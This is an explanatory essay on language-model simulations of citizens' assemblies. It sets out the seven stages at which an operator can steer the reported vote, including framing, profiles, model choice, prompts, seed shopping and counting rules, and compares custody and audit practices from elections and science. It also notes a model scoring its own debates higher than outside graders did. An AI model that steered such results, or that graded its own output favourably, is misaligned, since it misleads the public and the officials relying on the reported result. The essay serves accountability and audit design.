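# Custody and Transparency for AI Systems That Simulate Public Deliberation

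## What a simulated public deliberation is and where it can be steered

A simulated public deliberation is a computer simulation in which artificial citizens discuss a political question and then vote on it. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes every speech and casts every vote. The simulation is modelled on the minipublic, a small group of people chosen by lot to mirror a population, who hear evidence, argue with each other and recommend a decision. Minipublics such as citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls take weeks or months and cost a great deal. A simulated public can finish in minutes, and its operator (the body that runs the simulation and reports the result) can run it again at any time.

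That convenience is also a problem, because an operator can rerun a simulated assembly forty times in an afternoon, changing the participants, the wording or the model between attempts, until the vote comes out the way they want. Nobody can reconvene a real assembly that many times.

In an invented example, a city council is considering a plan to charge households more per litre of water once their use passes a certain level. It asks an operator to simulate an assembly of 100 citizens, who debate the plan and vote. If nobody interfered, the plan would get 48% support, meaning 48 yes votes on average over many runs of the simulation. Anyone who wanted to announce a majority for the plan would need three more yes votes than that average.

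### From a language model to a simulated citizen

A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and computes a probability for every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation, so it produces a speech one token at a time. The model's weights, often many billions of learned numbers, determine the probabilities for a given prompt. Developers train the model by having it predict enormous quantities of human writing and adjusting the weights to reduce its errors. Fine-tuning is a further, shorter round of training on a narrower set of examples.

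How the program picks a word depends on the sampling temperature, $T$. The model gives each candidate word $i$ a score $z_i$, and the probability of picking that word is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ the program picks each word with the probability the model gives it. Lower temperatures make the most likely word even more likely, and at 0 the program always picks it. Suppose the model gives one citizen in the invented water assembly a 52% chance of voting no on the plan and a 48% chance of voting yes. That citizen votes yes in 48% of attempts at temperature 1, in 31% at 0.1, and never at 0. An assembly of 100 identical citizens would reject the plan unanimously at temperature 0.

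Above temperature 0 the picks are random, and the computer generates them from a starting number called the seed. If nothing else changes, reusing the seed should reproduce the same debate, while changing it gives different speeches and perhaps a different result. If each of the 100 invented water voters said yes with probability 0.48, independently of the others, the yes total would typically vary by about five votes either side of 48. About three runs in ten would show a majority for the plan, even if no one had done anything wrong.

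To turn the model into a simulated citizen, the operator puts a profile in the prompt. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) includes the simple prompts used in its experiments. Each begins by instructing the model that it is a South Korean citizen with the profile below, which lists age, sex, region, education, occupation and household, followed by a short life story. For a vote, the researchers add two positions and require the model to choose one. For a speech, they add the discussion so far and ask for two to four sentences. Six simulated citizens debate for three rounds, each speaking once per round in random order, and the researchers poll them privately before the debate and after each round. They set the temperature to 0 for votes and 1 for speeches. All six citizens run on the same weights and differ only in the text of their profiles.

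Profiles differ in how closely they follow real people. Claudio Novelli, a researcher at Yale's Digital Ethics Lab interviewed in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), studies when political parties can rely on simulated focus groups, and his work places the options on a spectrum. The flimsiest is a voter made up by a chatbot. At the other end is the digital twin, built from everything available about one real individual. Synthetic populations fall in between and copy the statistical make-up of a group without copying its members. A digital twin's represented person, the one for whom the simulated citizen speaks, has a name and could object. It is much less clear who could object to a synthetic population, because it represents a category of people.

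### What people want simulated publics for

Mother Jones reported that Qualtrics and Synthetic Users already sell "silicon" respondents, language models that answer survey questions in the guise of many different people. These respondents don't debate one another. The proposals for simulated publics that deliberate came largely from people addressing a different problem, that AI systems raise far more questions of value than any real assembly could answer.

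Jan Leike's *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values* (2023), written while he worked at OpenAI, describes an early and detailed version of simulated public deliberation. Leike wrote that employees of technology companies mostly decided on their own how a chatbot should respond to things like a question about abortion or a request for a racist joke. He estimated that a reasonably representative minipublic costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, which is too expensive for the millions of judgments that go into training a model.

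In Leike's proposal, the builders collect questions about values, for instance from chatbot conversations where people disagree about the proper answer. They pay people of varied backgrounds to deliberate on those questions, with an AI assistant supplying facts, and record everything. Each participant might also write a page or two about the experiences that shaped their views. The builders then fine-tune a language model on the recordings to imitate how a participant argued and decided, given that participant's background text. For a new question, they run several copies of the model with different backgrounds, let them debate, and combine the outcomes into one answer. Leike imagines a button beside each ChatGPT answer that would let a user contest it by starting a simulated minipublic, then read the debate or join it.

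He offers this as a cheap approximation and wants people to keep making the important decisions and builders to keep checking some outcomes against real people. He concedes several weaknesses that bear directly on steering. The outcome depends heavily on the method that combines the votes, and a bad method can spoil the whole exercise. The people who supply the recordings have far more influence on the outcome than anyone else. Since no human made the decision, there is nobody to blame for it.

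Some scholars of deliberative democracy make a more modest case, in which simulations inform human deliberation but never replace it. A trainee facilitator could practise on a simulated group. A health official facing a new epidemic could generate a draft debate within minutes and put it before the affected communities, giving them something concrete to dispute. These scholars would consider it an undemocratic shortcut to let the simulation make the decision. They also ask operators to disclose the model, the training data, the prompts and how many times they ran the simulation. Operators would probably find the number of runs easiest to leave out.

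Related work gives each person an AI proxy. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) describes an attempt to predict individuals' political preferences from survey data on the 2022 Brazilian election. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) builds agents from people's choices between pairs of policy proposals. It also reviews efforts to have such agents respond to one another, which moves from predicting preferences toward simulating debate.

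Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, instead used a simulated assembly as a target for reshaping another model's preferences. They had found that language models hold fairly coherent preferences, some of them disturbing, such as valuing lives in one country above lives in another. To replace these with something more defensible, they chose the preferences of a citizens' assembly. For each of 12,746 choices between two outcomes, they drew six citizen profiles from United States census data and had Meta's Llama-3.3-70B vote as each citizen. The share of the six who preferred an outcome became the target probability for that outcome. They then fine-tuned a smaller model on about four fifths of the choices. On the rest, its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 41.7% to 79.6%.

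With six voters, a single vote moves the target by 17 percentage points. *Utility Engineering* shows a discussion and consensus phase in its overview of the method, but the detailed procedure in its appendix contains only profiles and votes, which makes it doubtful that the six deliberated. Fine-tuning a model on the votes also carries any steering further than publishing them would, because the model brings the assembly's preferences into later conversations with users who have never heard of the assembly.

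The most ambitious use is to settle humanity's long-term values. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for an extremely advanced AI. It would do what existing people would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it could, and understood and controlled themselves better, to the extent that these improved people would agree. Leike presents his scheme as a cautious step in that direction. His simulated citizens represent people as they are now, and when people change their minds, the builders must record new deliberations, so moral progress stays at human speed.

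Steering matters more here than in any other use. If a council adopts a bad water tariff, residents see it on their bills and complain, and the council repeals it. But no one can poll an idealised humanity to check whether a simulation got it right, and if the result becomes the goal of a very powerful system, there may be no institution left that can reverse it. Idealising people also creates another way to steer the result, because Leike considers it an unsolved problem how to make simulated people more capable deliberators without changing their values. Until someone solves it, whoever specifies what "wiser" means supplies part of the answer, and can do so without altering any votes.

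### Seven stages and who controls them

Somebody makes choices at seven stages between the question and the reported result. The table lists the stages in order, with examples from the invented water assembly.

| Stage | Who controls it | How it could move the result | What trace that would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | The client or the operator | Ask about "fair charges for heavy users" instead of "higher water bills"; omit a cost from the briefing | The final wording is visible if the operator publishes it; the wordings it tried and dropped are not |
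| Choosing profiles | The operator, and whoever supplies the population data | Seat more renters and fewer owners of large gardens | Outsiders can compare published profiles with a census; discarded sets leave nothing |
| Choosing the model | The operator; the developer, who sets the weights | Try several models and keep the one that likes the plan best | The model's name, if disclosed; trials appear only in usage logs, and altered weights do not show in a transcript |
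| Writing prompts | The operator | Add a line that reminds every citizen of last summer's drought | Plain in the full prompts, invisible in the speeches alone |
| Running the debate | The operator; the company that hosts the model | Give supporters the last word; stop after the most favourable round | The transcript shows order and length, but not whether the operator fixed them beforehand |
| Selecting runs | The operator | Run 20 seeds and report the one with 53 yes votes | None in the reported run; perhaps a suspicious bill from the hosting company |
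| Counting and summarising | The operator, or a second model that drafts the summary | Leave out abstentions; open the summary with the supporters' case | Anyone with the raw votes can recount; a summary on its own hides the choice |

Jang and colleagues varied enough stages to give an idea of how far each can move a result. Their aim was to test whether simulated citizens resemble real ones (they mostly did not), not to steer the result.

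The same researchers found that *framing* can greatly change the result. They asked simulated Koreans whether renewable energy or recycling and waste management deserved priority as a climate technology. When the question was a plain choice between the two, 12% picked renewables. When the simulated citizens received the original human questionnaire, which had a longer list of options and its own scoring rule, the figure was 94%. The briefing is also a form of framing. In a separate test, the researchers built 498 simulated citizens from the records of real respondents to a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Two summaries of almost identical length, one for each side, lowered support for resuming in five of the six models tested, by as much as 28 points. In the real panel, support rose by about two points over the corresponding stage.

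The amount of detail in the *profiles* mattered more than the mix of people. On the climate technology question, simulated citizens with only a line of demographics chose renewables 76% of the time, against 12% for those with a full life story. Reweighting the citizens to match the composition of the human survey barely changed the gap between simulated and human answers. These results cover only one set of questions, and a lopsided assembly could still matter a great deal elsewhere. Some operators may not choose the profiles at all. In one recipe from the deliberation scholars, the chatbot invents the ten participants, so the same model generates both the public and its opinions.

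Changing the *model* also changed the results a lot. Before any briefing, support for resuming construction among the same 498 profiles ranged from 29% to 89%, depending on which of the six models generated the answers. Support in the real panel was 57%. An operator free to choose the model could have reported either a heavy defeat or a large win for resuming construction, while still describing the profiles honestly.

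*Prompts* can change the outcome with a single line. After three rounds of debate on the reactors, all six models ended with a majority for halting construction. The researchers then added one line to the first speaking prompt, stating which side the citizen's real counterpart had taken at the start of the poll, and five of the six ended with a majority for resuming. Both versions are defensible, because the line gives true information about a real person and leaving it out lets the citizen argue freely. An operator who wanted a particular outcome could pick whichever version favoured it and give a good reason for the choice.

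*Utility Engineering* is a subtler case. It used equal numbers of simulated Democrats and Republicans, and no independents. The standing instruction was that Democrats "do not assume far left ideologies" and that Republicans "do not assume moderate ideologies". This appears to move Democrats toward the centre and Republicans away from it, but it may have been meant to correct a model that makes Democrats too extreme and Republicans too moderate. Outsiders can debate this only because the prompt is public.

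The length of the *debate* alone can decide the outcome. After the briefing, two of the six models showed a majority for resuming, but after three rounds they showed a majority for halting, so an operator who cut the discussion would have reported the opposite conclusion. The shift also needs little discussion. When Jang and colleagues hid all other speeches from each citizen in their debates on environmental and family policy, the rooms ended in nearly the same place in five of six models. A transcript that reads like persuasion may mostly record where the model was heading anyway. This fits earlier work by Taubenfeld and colleagues, who found that simulated partisans drifted toward the underlying model's own stance. Temperature seems to have less effect. *Utility Engineering* found that changing it hardly altered the average preferences of two OpenAI models, with correlations above 0.99.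 It could still tip citizens who are almost evenly split, and an operator has the most to gain from steering a close vote.

*Selecting runs* needs no change to the design, because results vary by themselves. When Jang and colleagues asked their simulated citizens the same question again, with no discussion in between, 16% of the answers from their main model changed, and 5 to 30% across all six models. Reporting only a favourable seed is called seed shopping. An operator can do the same with configurations, which are full sets of choices of model, settings, prompts, profiles and counting rule. This is hard to police because good practice looks the same from outside. Leike recommends rerunning a simulated deliberation with different backgrounds to learn whether the conclusion holds. Twenty such runs are a robustness check if the operator reports them all, but steering if it picks one for its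 outcome and doesn't disclose the rest.

*Counting* is the last stage, and ordinary arithmetic is enough to steer it. Suppose 48 citizens in the invented water assembly vote yes, 42 vote no and 10 abstain. The plan has the support of 48% of the assembly and 53% of those who took a side. Leike lists more complex rules, including ranked voting and quadratic voting, which lets a minority put extra weight on an issue it cares about intensely. Each could produce a different winner from the same debate. Summaries are another place where the result can be steered when a model writes or grades them. GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model, scored the quality of reasoning in its own debates at 2.75 out of 3, while two models from other companies gave the same speeches 1.95 on average.

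### Steering, honest error and slant

Steering means deliberately moving the simulated result toward an outcome someone prefers. Most of the swings above came from researchers trying several reasonable designs and publishing the results, not from steering.

An operator can make an honest error, such as wording a question badly or miscopying a census table and seating too many pensioners. The model can also be slanted before the operator does anything. Stanford HAI (2023), Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, reported that models fine-tuned with human feedback represented the general public's opinions less well than models without that training. The developers were presumably trying to make a more helpful assistant. James Bisbee, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, told Mother Jones that simulated respondents are more polarised than real people, which he attributes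 to the partisan internet text in their training data.

All three can produce the same number. If the invented water assembly reports 53% support, a reader can't tell from that figure whether someone hunted for a seed, worded the question badly or happened to use a model that leans towards conservation charges. An operator that chooses a model because it knows the model favours the plan has also steered the result, even if it changed no weights or votes. This is a reason for anyone setting up a simulation to put safeguards on the choices, including a record of who made them, when, and what else was available. Motives are much harder to establish. An honest operator benefits from these safeguards as much as anyone, because it can show that it had no room to cheat.

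Transparency means that others can see what the operator did. It is easily confused with custody, which is recorded control over who can read, change or run each part of the simulation. Custody is meant to prevent anyone from taking a protected step alone. Such a step might need the consent of several trustees, who are independent parties such as a university, a court or a citizens' group.

Custody and transparency can each exist without the other. If the operator of the invented water assembly publishes its model, prompts, profiles, seed and full transcript, outsiders can inspect the reported run without knowing that the operator chose it from forty. If three trustees must approve every run but publish nothing, no single person can try seeds until one gives the result they want, but residents have only the trustees' word that the three did not agree on a result in private. Leike counts it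 as a strength of simulated deliberation that users could read the debates, adjust the settings and watch the outcome change. Users could learn a lot about how fragile a result is, but the operator can adjust the same settings before anyone else is watching.

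## How elections and science earn trust in a result

A resident who hears that the invented water assembly voted 53 to 47 for the plan is in much the same position as a losing candidate who hears a total read off a machine. The figure may be right, but each of them has only the word of the people who produced it. Election officials and scientists faced this problem long before anyone simulated an assembly. Election practices are more useful for stopping a dishonest operator, while scientific practices are more useful for finding out whether someone else who repeated the work would get the same result.

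### Why a vote count should not depend on software

After the disputed US presidential election of 2000, many states bought touchscreen machines that recorded and counted votes in memory, with no paper record. Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Declaration of Software Independence* that an error in such a machine, or a change to its program, could alter the outcome without leaving a trace. Inspecting the code doesn't solve this, because voting machines run on millions of lines of it and no county could afford to have that much code proved correct. Inspectors would also have to show that every machine ran the inspected version throughout election day. Letting critics read the code, as Swiss Post does with its online voting system, reveals some faults but doesn't prove that the inspected version is the one in use.

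*On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems* (Rivest and Wack, 2006) calls a voting system software-independent if an undetected fault or alteration in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome. The journal version (Rivest, 2008) turns this definition into a thought experiment in which an adversary can secretly replace all the voting software. The system fails the test if she can then change who wins without fear of detection.

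A paperless touchscreen fails the test, while hand-marked paper ballots counted by a scanner pass because people can recount them. These ballots can also meet a stronger version, which requires that officials be able to correct a wrong outcome without holding another election. Rivest's maxim was "Verify the election results, not the voting system", and the US Voluntary Voting System Guidelines have included the principle since 2021.

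End-to-end verifiable voting pursues the same goal with cryptography. The voting device encrypts the vote and gives the voter a receipt that doesn't reveal her choice. Officials post all the encrypted votes on a public board, where she can look for hers, and publish a mathematical proof that the total matches the posted votes. Several officials usually share the key that unlocks the total. To catch a device that encrypts the wrong choice, a voter can require it to reveal the choice it encrypted. The device must commit to the encryption before she indicates whether she will check it. A checked vote doesn't count, so she votes again.

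Even so, this gives the public little evidence unless people know how many voters checked, how carefully, and what they found. Appel and Stark (2020), in *Evidence-Based Elections*, considered paperless versions too immature for public elections, partly because a hacked phone can encrypt the wrong vote before any of the protections take effect.

### Keeping the paper trustworthy

A recount is reliable only if the paper ballots are complete and unaltered. Chain of custody is the record of who held the ballots, when, and in what condition. Jamroga and colleagues give an example of a serious check in which officials, before opening a box, compare its seal with a photograph of the seal taken at the polling place. If someone has disturbed the seal, the officials interview everyone who had the box, examine each ballot for forgery, and compare the number of ballots with the number of signatures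 in the poll book. Lindeman and Stark (2012), in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*, warn that an audit "might be mere theater" without convincing evidence that nobody altered, added or lost ballots.

Public observation lets people outside the election office watch all of this. Observers can see that the ballot box is empty in the morning and follow the count at night, without any training in computer science. Lindeman and Stark want the arithmetic of an audit to be simple enough for observers to repeat with pencil and paper.

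It also matters whether the voter or a machine marked the ballot. Ballot-marking devices let a voter choose on a screen and then print a ballot for her to check. Rivest counted them as software-independent, assuming that enough voters would read the printout. Later evidence undermines that assumption. Appel and Stark cite a study of a 2018 election in Tennessee in which 47% of voters never looked at the printed ballot, and the rest looked for an average of 3.9 seconds at a ballot with 18 contests. In an experiment where the device deliberately changed one vote per ballot, only 7% of voters noticed. At that rate, if a hacked device altered 5% of the votes, 4.65% would stay altered and about one voter in 285 would complain. No official would cancel an election over that, especially since a voter can't prove which button she pressed.

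Appel and Stark therefore ask for more than software independence. A system should be contestable, meaning that whenever software causes a wrong outcome, there is public evidence that the outcome shouldn't be trusted. It should also be defensible, meaning that officials with a correct outcome can prove it to doubters, whatever went wrong with the software. Both requirements are part of the idea of an evidence-based election, which Appel and Stark credit to a 2012 paper by Philip Stark and David Wagner. In such an election, officials should find the true winner and give the electorate convincing evidence that they did. Jamroga and colleagues add that officials who lack such evidence should admit it.

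### Checking a result with 63 ballots

Risk-limiting audits supply much of the evidence for trusting an election result, often without a full hand count. Auditors compare randomly drawn paper ballots with the reported result and keep drawing until the evidence for that result is strong enough or they have counted every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that they stop early if the reported winner actually lost, not the chance that the reported result is wrong.

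Suppose the council in the invented example puts its water plan to a real referendum. Scanners read 20,000 ballots and report 11,000 for and 9,000 against. The diluted margin, which is the winner's lead divided by all ballots cast, is 2,000/20,000, or 10%. If the plan did not win, the scanners must have inflated its lead by at least 2,000 votes. A single misreading can inflate the lead by at most two votes, by turning a no into a yes, so the scanners must have misread at least 1,000 ballots, or one in twenty. The chance that $n$ randomly drawn ballots include none of the misread ones is at most $0.95^n$, which drops below 5% at 59 draws.

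That simple version has no room for mistakes, and scanners do misread faint marks. Lindeman and Stark's rule for comparing individual ballots starts from a slightly larger sample and extends it when errors turn up. Leaving out errors that cost the winner votes, which shorten the audit, the auditors can stop once

$$n \ge \frac{2\gamma\ln(1/\alpha) + 1.4\,(o_1 + 5o_2)}{m}$$

Here $m$ is the diluted margin, $\alpha$ is the risk limit, and $o_1$ and $o_2$ are the numbers of sampled ballots that overstated the lead by one and two votes. The constant $\gamma$, which Lindeman and Stark set at 1.03905, allows for errors in the sample. At their risk limit of 10%, the first term is 4.8, and a sample of 48 ballots is enough in the invented referendum if it contains no errors. At a 5% risk limit, the first term is 6.2 and the formula gives 62.3, so auditors need 63 ballots. A misreading that inflated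 the lead by one vote adds 14 ballots to the required sample, and a no vote that the scanner read as a yes adds 70.

The formula doesn't include the total number of ballots, so a sample of 63 would also be enough for 20 million. The rule assumes above all that the paper ballots are intact. It also assumes that every ballot is equally likely to be drawn each time, that auditors can find any ballot they draw, and that the voting system reports how it read each one. Many systems can't report readings of single ballots, and auditors then have to examine many more. At a 10% risk limit, a ballot-polling audit, in which auditors look only at the paper, would take about 480 ballots for a winner with 55% of the vote, while the comparison method would take 48. Georgia's 2022 audit compared whole batches and tabulated more than 231,000 ballot cards. Stark (2023) estimated that a newer method would have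 needed about 1,300.

In 2011, the voting system in Merced County, California, couldn't report how it had read individual ballots, so a doctoral student wrote separate software to read images of all 7,120. He posted his readings online before the audit so that anyone could confirm they didn't change. Four people in the room each supplied two digits of the seed used to randomly select ballots to check (auditors elsewhere roll dice). All 198 ballots in the sample matched the student's readings, and his winners matched the county's. People could trust the student's software because they could check its readings against the paper ballots.

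### Re-running a study and repeating it

When scientists say that a finding holds up, they can mean that it is reproducible or that it is replicable. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, and replicability as getting consistent results from separate studies of the same question, each with its own data. Scientists usually expect a computational re-run to give nearly identical output, down to the last digit, whereas separate studies can agree to different degrees.

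SCORE, a programme of 865 researchers, measured how often data are shared and results can be reproduced in the social and behavioural sciences, using papers published from 2009 to 2018. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) looked at 600 papers and could get data from the original researchers for only 24%. They tested 143 papers, including some for which they rebuilt the data from original sources. The numbers came out exactly as published for 54% and at least approximately for 74%. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), where both data and code had been provided, 77% of papers reproduced exactly and 91% at least approximately, compared with 11% and 38% where the team had to rebuild the data. In the accepted manuscript by Miske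 and colleagues, simply running the code worked with minimal effort for about 63% of the papers with both data and code.

Journals can raise these rates by requiring authors to share data and code. In *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026) examined 110 articles from journals with this requirement and reproduced more than 85% of the claims.

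Replication is harder. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) covers 274 claims from 164 papers, and about half the papers (49.3%) held up in new data. The typical effect shrank from a correlation of 0.25 to 0.10. The replication rate depended on how success was judged, ranging from 29% to 75% across thirteen methods. Some of the shrinkage comes from selection. The researchers replicated only positive findings, and they estimated from a subsample of 200 papers that about 90% of all reported claims were statistically significant. Publishing mostly successes is somewhat like an operator reporting only the simulation runs in which the plan passes. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their design before they collect data, is one remedy.

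SCORE also had at least five analysts reanalyse the data from each of 100 papers in their own way. They reached the original conclusion 74% of the time, but only 34% of the reanalyses gave a result within a narrow range of the original. Reanalysing data in this way is much like rerunning a simulated assembly with a different but equally reasonable configuration.

Across the programme, the different measures of credibility were only weakly related, so a successful re-run is poor evidence that a finding will replicate. Likewise, being able to re-run a simulation does not prove that it represented the public accurately.

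### The missing ballot

The table matches each practice with its nearest counterpart in a simulated public.

| Practice | What it relies on | Counterpart in a simulation | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of custody | Seals, logs and witnesses | Access logs, and published fingerprints of the model, prompts and profiles | A seal that breaks when someone copies a file and tries it in private |
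| Public observation | A process people can watch and follow | Live access to runs, settings and transcripts | A computation that observers can follow by eye |
| Software independence | Votes recorded without trusting the counting software | Outsiders who recompute the result from published files | Opinions that exist without the model |
| End-to-end verifiable voting | Voters who know how they voted | Represented people who check their simulated citizens | Anyone to ask, if the profiles are invented |
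| Risk-limiting audit | Intact ballots and a random draw | A full recount of the simulated votes | Independent ballots to compare them with |
| Reproducing a result | Shared data and code | A re-run with the same model, prompts and seed | Any new evidence about the public |
| Alternative analyses | Analysts who make their own choices | Runs with other models and wordings | Assurance that the models don't share the same errors |
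| Replication | New data from the world | Answers from real people | People who went through the same debate |

Most of the gaps in the right-hand column exist because simulated publics have no equivalent of a marked ballot. Voters mark their ballots before any scanner reads them, so the scanner's software can misreport a mark but can't have created it. In a simulation, a citizen's vote doesn't exist until the model that also writes the citizen's speeches produces it.

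A saved file of 100 votes is closer to a paperless touchscreen voting machine's end-of-day printout than to a box of ballots. Appel and Stark grant that officials can use such printouts to check that they added up the precinct totals correctly, but the printouts can't be used to check the program that made the entries.

Rivest described a small version of this problem, in which voting software might show one candidate's name in slightly brighter letters and so nudge people toward that candidate. Rivest put this outside software independence, because there is no correct outcome to protect until the voter has chosen. That exclusion covers a few tricks of screen design in an election, but almost everything that shapes the result of a simulation, because the framing, profiles, prompts and weights all influence the simulated citizen's vote before it is cast.

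Outsiders can check whether the stated model, prompts and seed produced a simulation's stated vote more thoroughly than they can check an election. They can recount all 100 votes in a minute and run the whole debate again, which nobody can do with real voters. But a re-run can't show whether the public would have reached the same conclusion. Suppose the operator of the invented water assembly left the cost to large families out of the briefing, and that this produced 53 yes votes. Everyone who repeats the run with the same briefing and seed should get the same speeches and the same 53 yes votes, which would show only that the operator followed the stated procedure.

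Randomness makes even that weaker than it sounds. The simplest formal definition that Jamroga and colleagues give counts altered software as harmless if the correct software could also have produced each of its results. They note that software could remove some of the legitimate results and still pass. This matters little in elections, where chance usually enters only when officials break a tie or transfer votes. But in the invented water assembly, about three in ten runs of the correct software end in a majority for the plan, so a program could discard all the other runs and still meet the definition.

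Running several models and checking whether they agree doesn't help much either. Rivest considered a similar idea for elections, in which machines from different vendors would record the same votes side by side, and doubted that it would remove the dependence on software. In the nuclear power experiment by Jang and colleagues, the briefing moved five of six models in the opposite direction from the real panel, so anyone who relied on the models' agreement would have got the direction wrong.

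A member of a real assembly can complain that the briefing is slanted, vote against the plan anyway, and tell a reporter if the published tally gets her vote wrong. A simulated citizen's complaint would be more output from the model under suspicion, so it would not be an independent check. Real assemblies do share some limits with simulations. Nobody knows what all the residents would conclude after a month of hearings, and the organisers of a real assembly also write the briefing. Nor does the missing ballot show that any particular simulated result is false.

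### Can real people supply the missing record?

An operator can partly fix this by asking real people. It might ask the people being represented how they would vote, or put the question to a reference panel, a sample of real people who answer the same questions as the simulated public. Their answers don't come from the model, so they are an independent record for those people and that question.

The usefulness of this kind of audit depends on the assembly's size and the margin. Suppose each citizen in the hypothetical water assembly is a digital twin of a real resident. An auditor could treat the resident's own answer as the ballot and the twin's vote as the scanner's reading. If the vote is 53 to 47, the diluted margin is 6%, and at a 5% risk limit the formula calls for 104 draws from an assembly of 100. The operator may as well ask all 100 residents, and then it no longer needs the twins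 to learn how they would vote.

In a larger assembly with a wider margin, such as 10,000 twins and a 10% margin, checking 63 residents would be enough if every twin in the sample matched, but twins won't match people as closely as scanners match paper ballots. In Minnesota's 2008 Senate race, scanner totals agreed with the hand recount to about one part in ten thousand. When Jang and colleagues repeated a question, 16% of their main model's answers changed. If a resident's own answer stays the same, two different answers from her twin can't both be right, so a twin that changeable would be wrong at least 8% of the time. Each twin that votes yes for a resident who says no adds 70 people to the sample. If this happens in more than about one in 70 checks, the sample grows faster than the auditors can work through it, and errors in the other direction offset this only partly.

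The operator can settle for a looser check, testing only whether the simulated percentage is close to the real one. A random sample of 100 people is too small for a close vote, because chance alone can move its result by about ten points either way. The operator couldn't distinguish the 48% that the unsteered assembly would give from the 53% that someone wants. A sample of around 1,000 would reduce that margin to about three points.

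Whether residents give their own answers before or after seeing the model's probably matters too. The ballot-marking studies found that few people catch a wrong entry on a printout they have just been handed. Those voters were checking their own choices, not a simulated counterpart, but it would be risky to assume that residents would do better when asked whether a fluent speech in their name sounds right. It would be safer to have each resident write down her own answer before she sees what the model wrote, much as a voter records her own choices on a hand-marked ballot.

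Even a careful check of this kind mostly records what people think now. The simulation is meant to predict what they would think after hearing the evidence and arguing about it, and only real deliberation can show that directly. An operator could convene a real assembly on a few questions and compare the simulation's answers with the assembly's. How well the results apply to other questions depends on how similar those questions are, and a good match on water prices may not carry over to abortion. Human answers could cover only a tiny fraction of Leike's millions of value judgments.

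## Fix the design before any simulation is run

An operator will check only a few of its simulated questions against real people. For the rest, readers have to rely on how the operator chose the model, the prompts and the counting rule, and above all on whether it chose them before seeing the result. Reasonable designs produce such different results that an operator that chooses afterwards can get the one it wants with a design it can defend.

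### How far reasonable choices move a result

Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured the disagreement for silicon samples, which are survey answers from simulated respondents. His first study started with 85 real people who had filled in two questionnaires, one measuring belief in a just world (the idea that people generally get what they deserve) and the other comparing gut feelings toward African-Americans and European-Americans. The correlation between the two was 0.26, a fairly weak positive link.

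Cummins then had nine language models answer for the same people. He tested 252 configurations, which differed in the model, its temperature (or, for models that reason before answering, the amount of reasoning), the personal detail in the prompt, and whether the model received the questions all together, one questionnaire at a time or one question at a time. Some configurations produced too few usable answers or gave every person the same score, which left 232 for this comparison. Their correlations ranged from -0.40 to 0.78, so a researcher could have reported a strong positive link, a moderate negative one or none.

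Small changes to the configuration were enough to change the result. The most accurate configuration, GPT-3.5 at temperature 1 with detailed profiles and one question at a time, gave 0.24. Raising the temperature to 1.5 gave -0.18, and lowering it to 0.5 gave 0.00. Random sampling can't be the main explanation for the spread, because the 31 usable configurations at temperature 0 covered the same range, from -0.40 to 0.78.

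The human figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 85 people. When Cummins split them into random halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24. Configurations typically missed the human figure by 0.26, which is hardly worse. The study is therefore weak evidence that language models are bad at this task, but much better evidence that someone with many configurations to choose from can find almost any answer. In 99.7% of the splits, at least one configuration came closer to one half of the people than the other half did. The configuration that did this most often had no demographic information about the people it was supposed to represent.

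His second study revisited a 2023 paper by Argyle and colleagues, which had used GPT-3 to fill in answers to an American election survey, predicting one of a respondent's answers from the others. Argyle and colleagues then checked whether the simulated answers were related to each other as the real ones were, for example whether party and vote were as closely linked. The two patterns had a correlation of 0.72. Cummins repeated the exercise for 500 respondents with 66 configurations. In the 53 that gave enough usable answers, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. When he dropped age, gender and race, which some models refused to guess, all 66 were usable and the correlation ranged from 0.01 to 0.86.

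The original 0.72 was a real result, towards the upper end of the range, but nobody could have known from that number alone how much it depended on the configuration. There is also no good configuration to adopt for every study. GPT-3.5 at temperature 1.5 with full profiles did best in the second study but worse than about three quarters of the other configurations in the first.

Both studies concern survey answers, and Cummins warns against assuming that the results carry over to simulations in which agents interact. A debate adds choices, such as the number of rounds. In the South Korean reactor experiments, stopping earlier reversed the majority in two models. Those experiments give no reason to expect that the added choices make results more stable.

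Pollsters have a milder version of this problem. In 2016 Nate Cohn of the New York Times gave four teams the raw answers of 867 Florida voters and compared their estimates with one from the newspaper's own poll, run with Siena College. *Trump +1 in Florida* (Gelman, 2016) lists all five results. Four showed Hillary Clinton ahead, by 4, 3, 1 and 1 points, and the one from Gelman's own team showed Donald Trump ahead by 1. Gelman's team had adjusted for party registration because the sample contained more registered Democrats than the team expected among actual voters.

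In The Straits Times' *It's called 'silicon sampling' and it's going to ruin public opinion polling*, Leif Weatherby and Benjamin Recht find this spread alarming because it exceeded the usual margin of error. That comparison is a little unfair because the usual margin, about 3.3 points for 867 people, applies to one candidate's share, and the margin on the lead is nearly twice as large. Gelman came to think the differences were smaller than they looked, since a 5-point range in the lead means either candidate's share typically varies by only about one point.

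Even so, all five pollsters worked from the same real answers and could only decide how to weight them. The operator of a simulated public also decides how to produce the answers.

### A match that didn't last

An operator could sensibly choose the configuration that best matches real people, but a search through hundreds of configurations will also find some that match only by luck. Cummins tested this by randomly splitting the people in his first study into two halves. He used one half for calibration, to choose the best-fitting configuration, and kept the other for confirmation.

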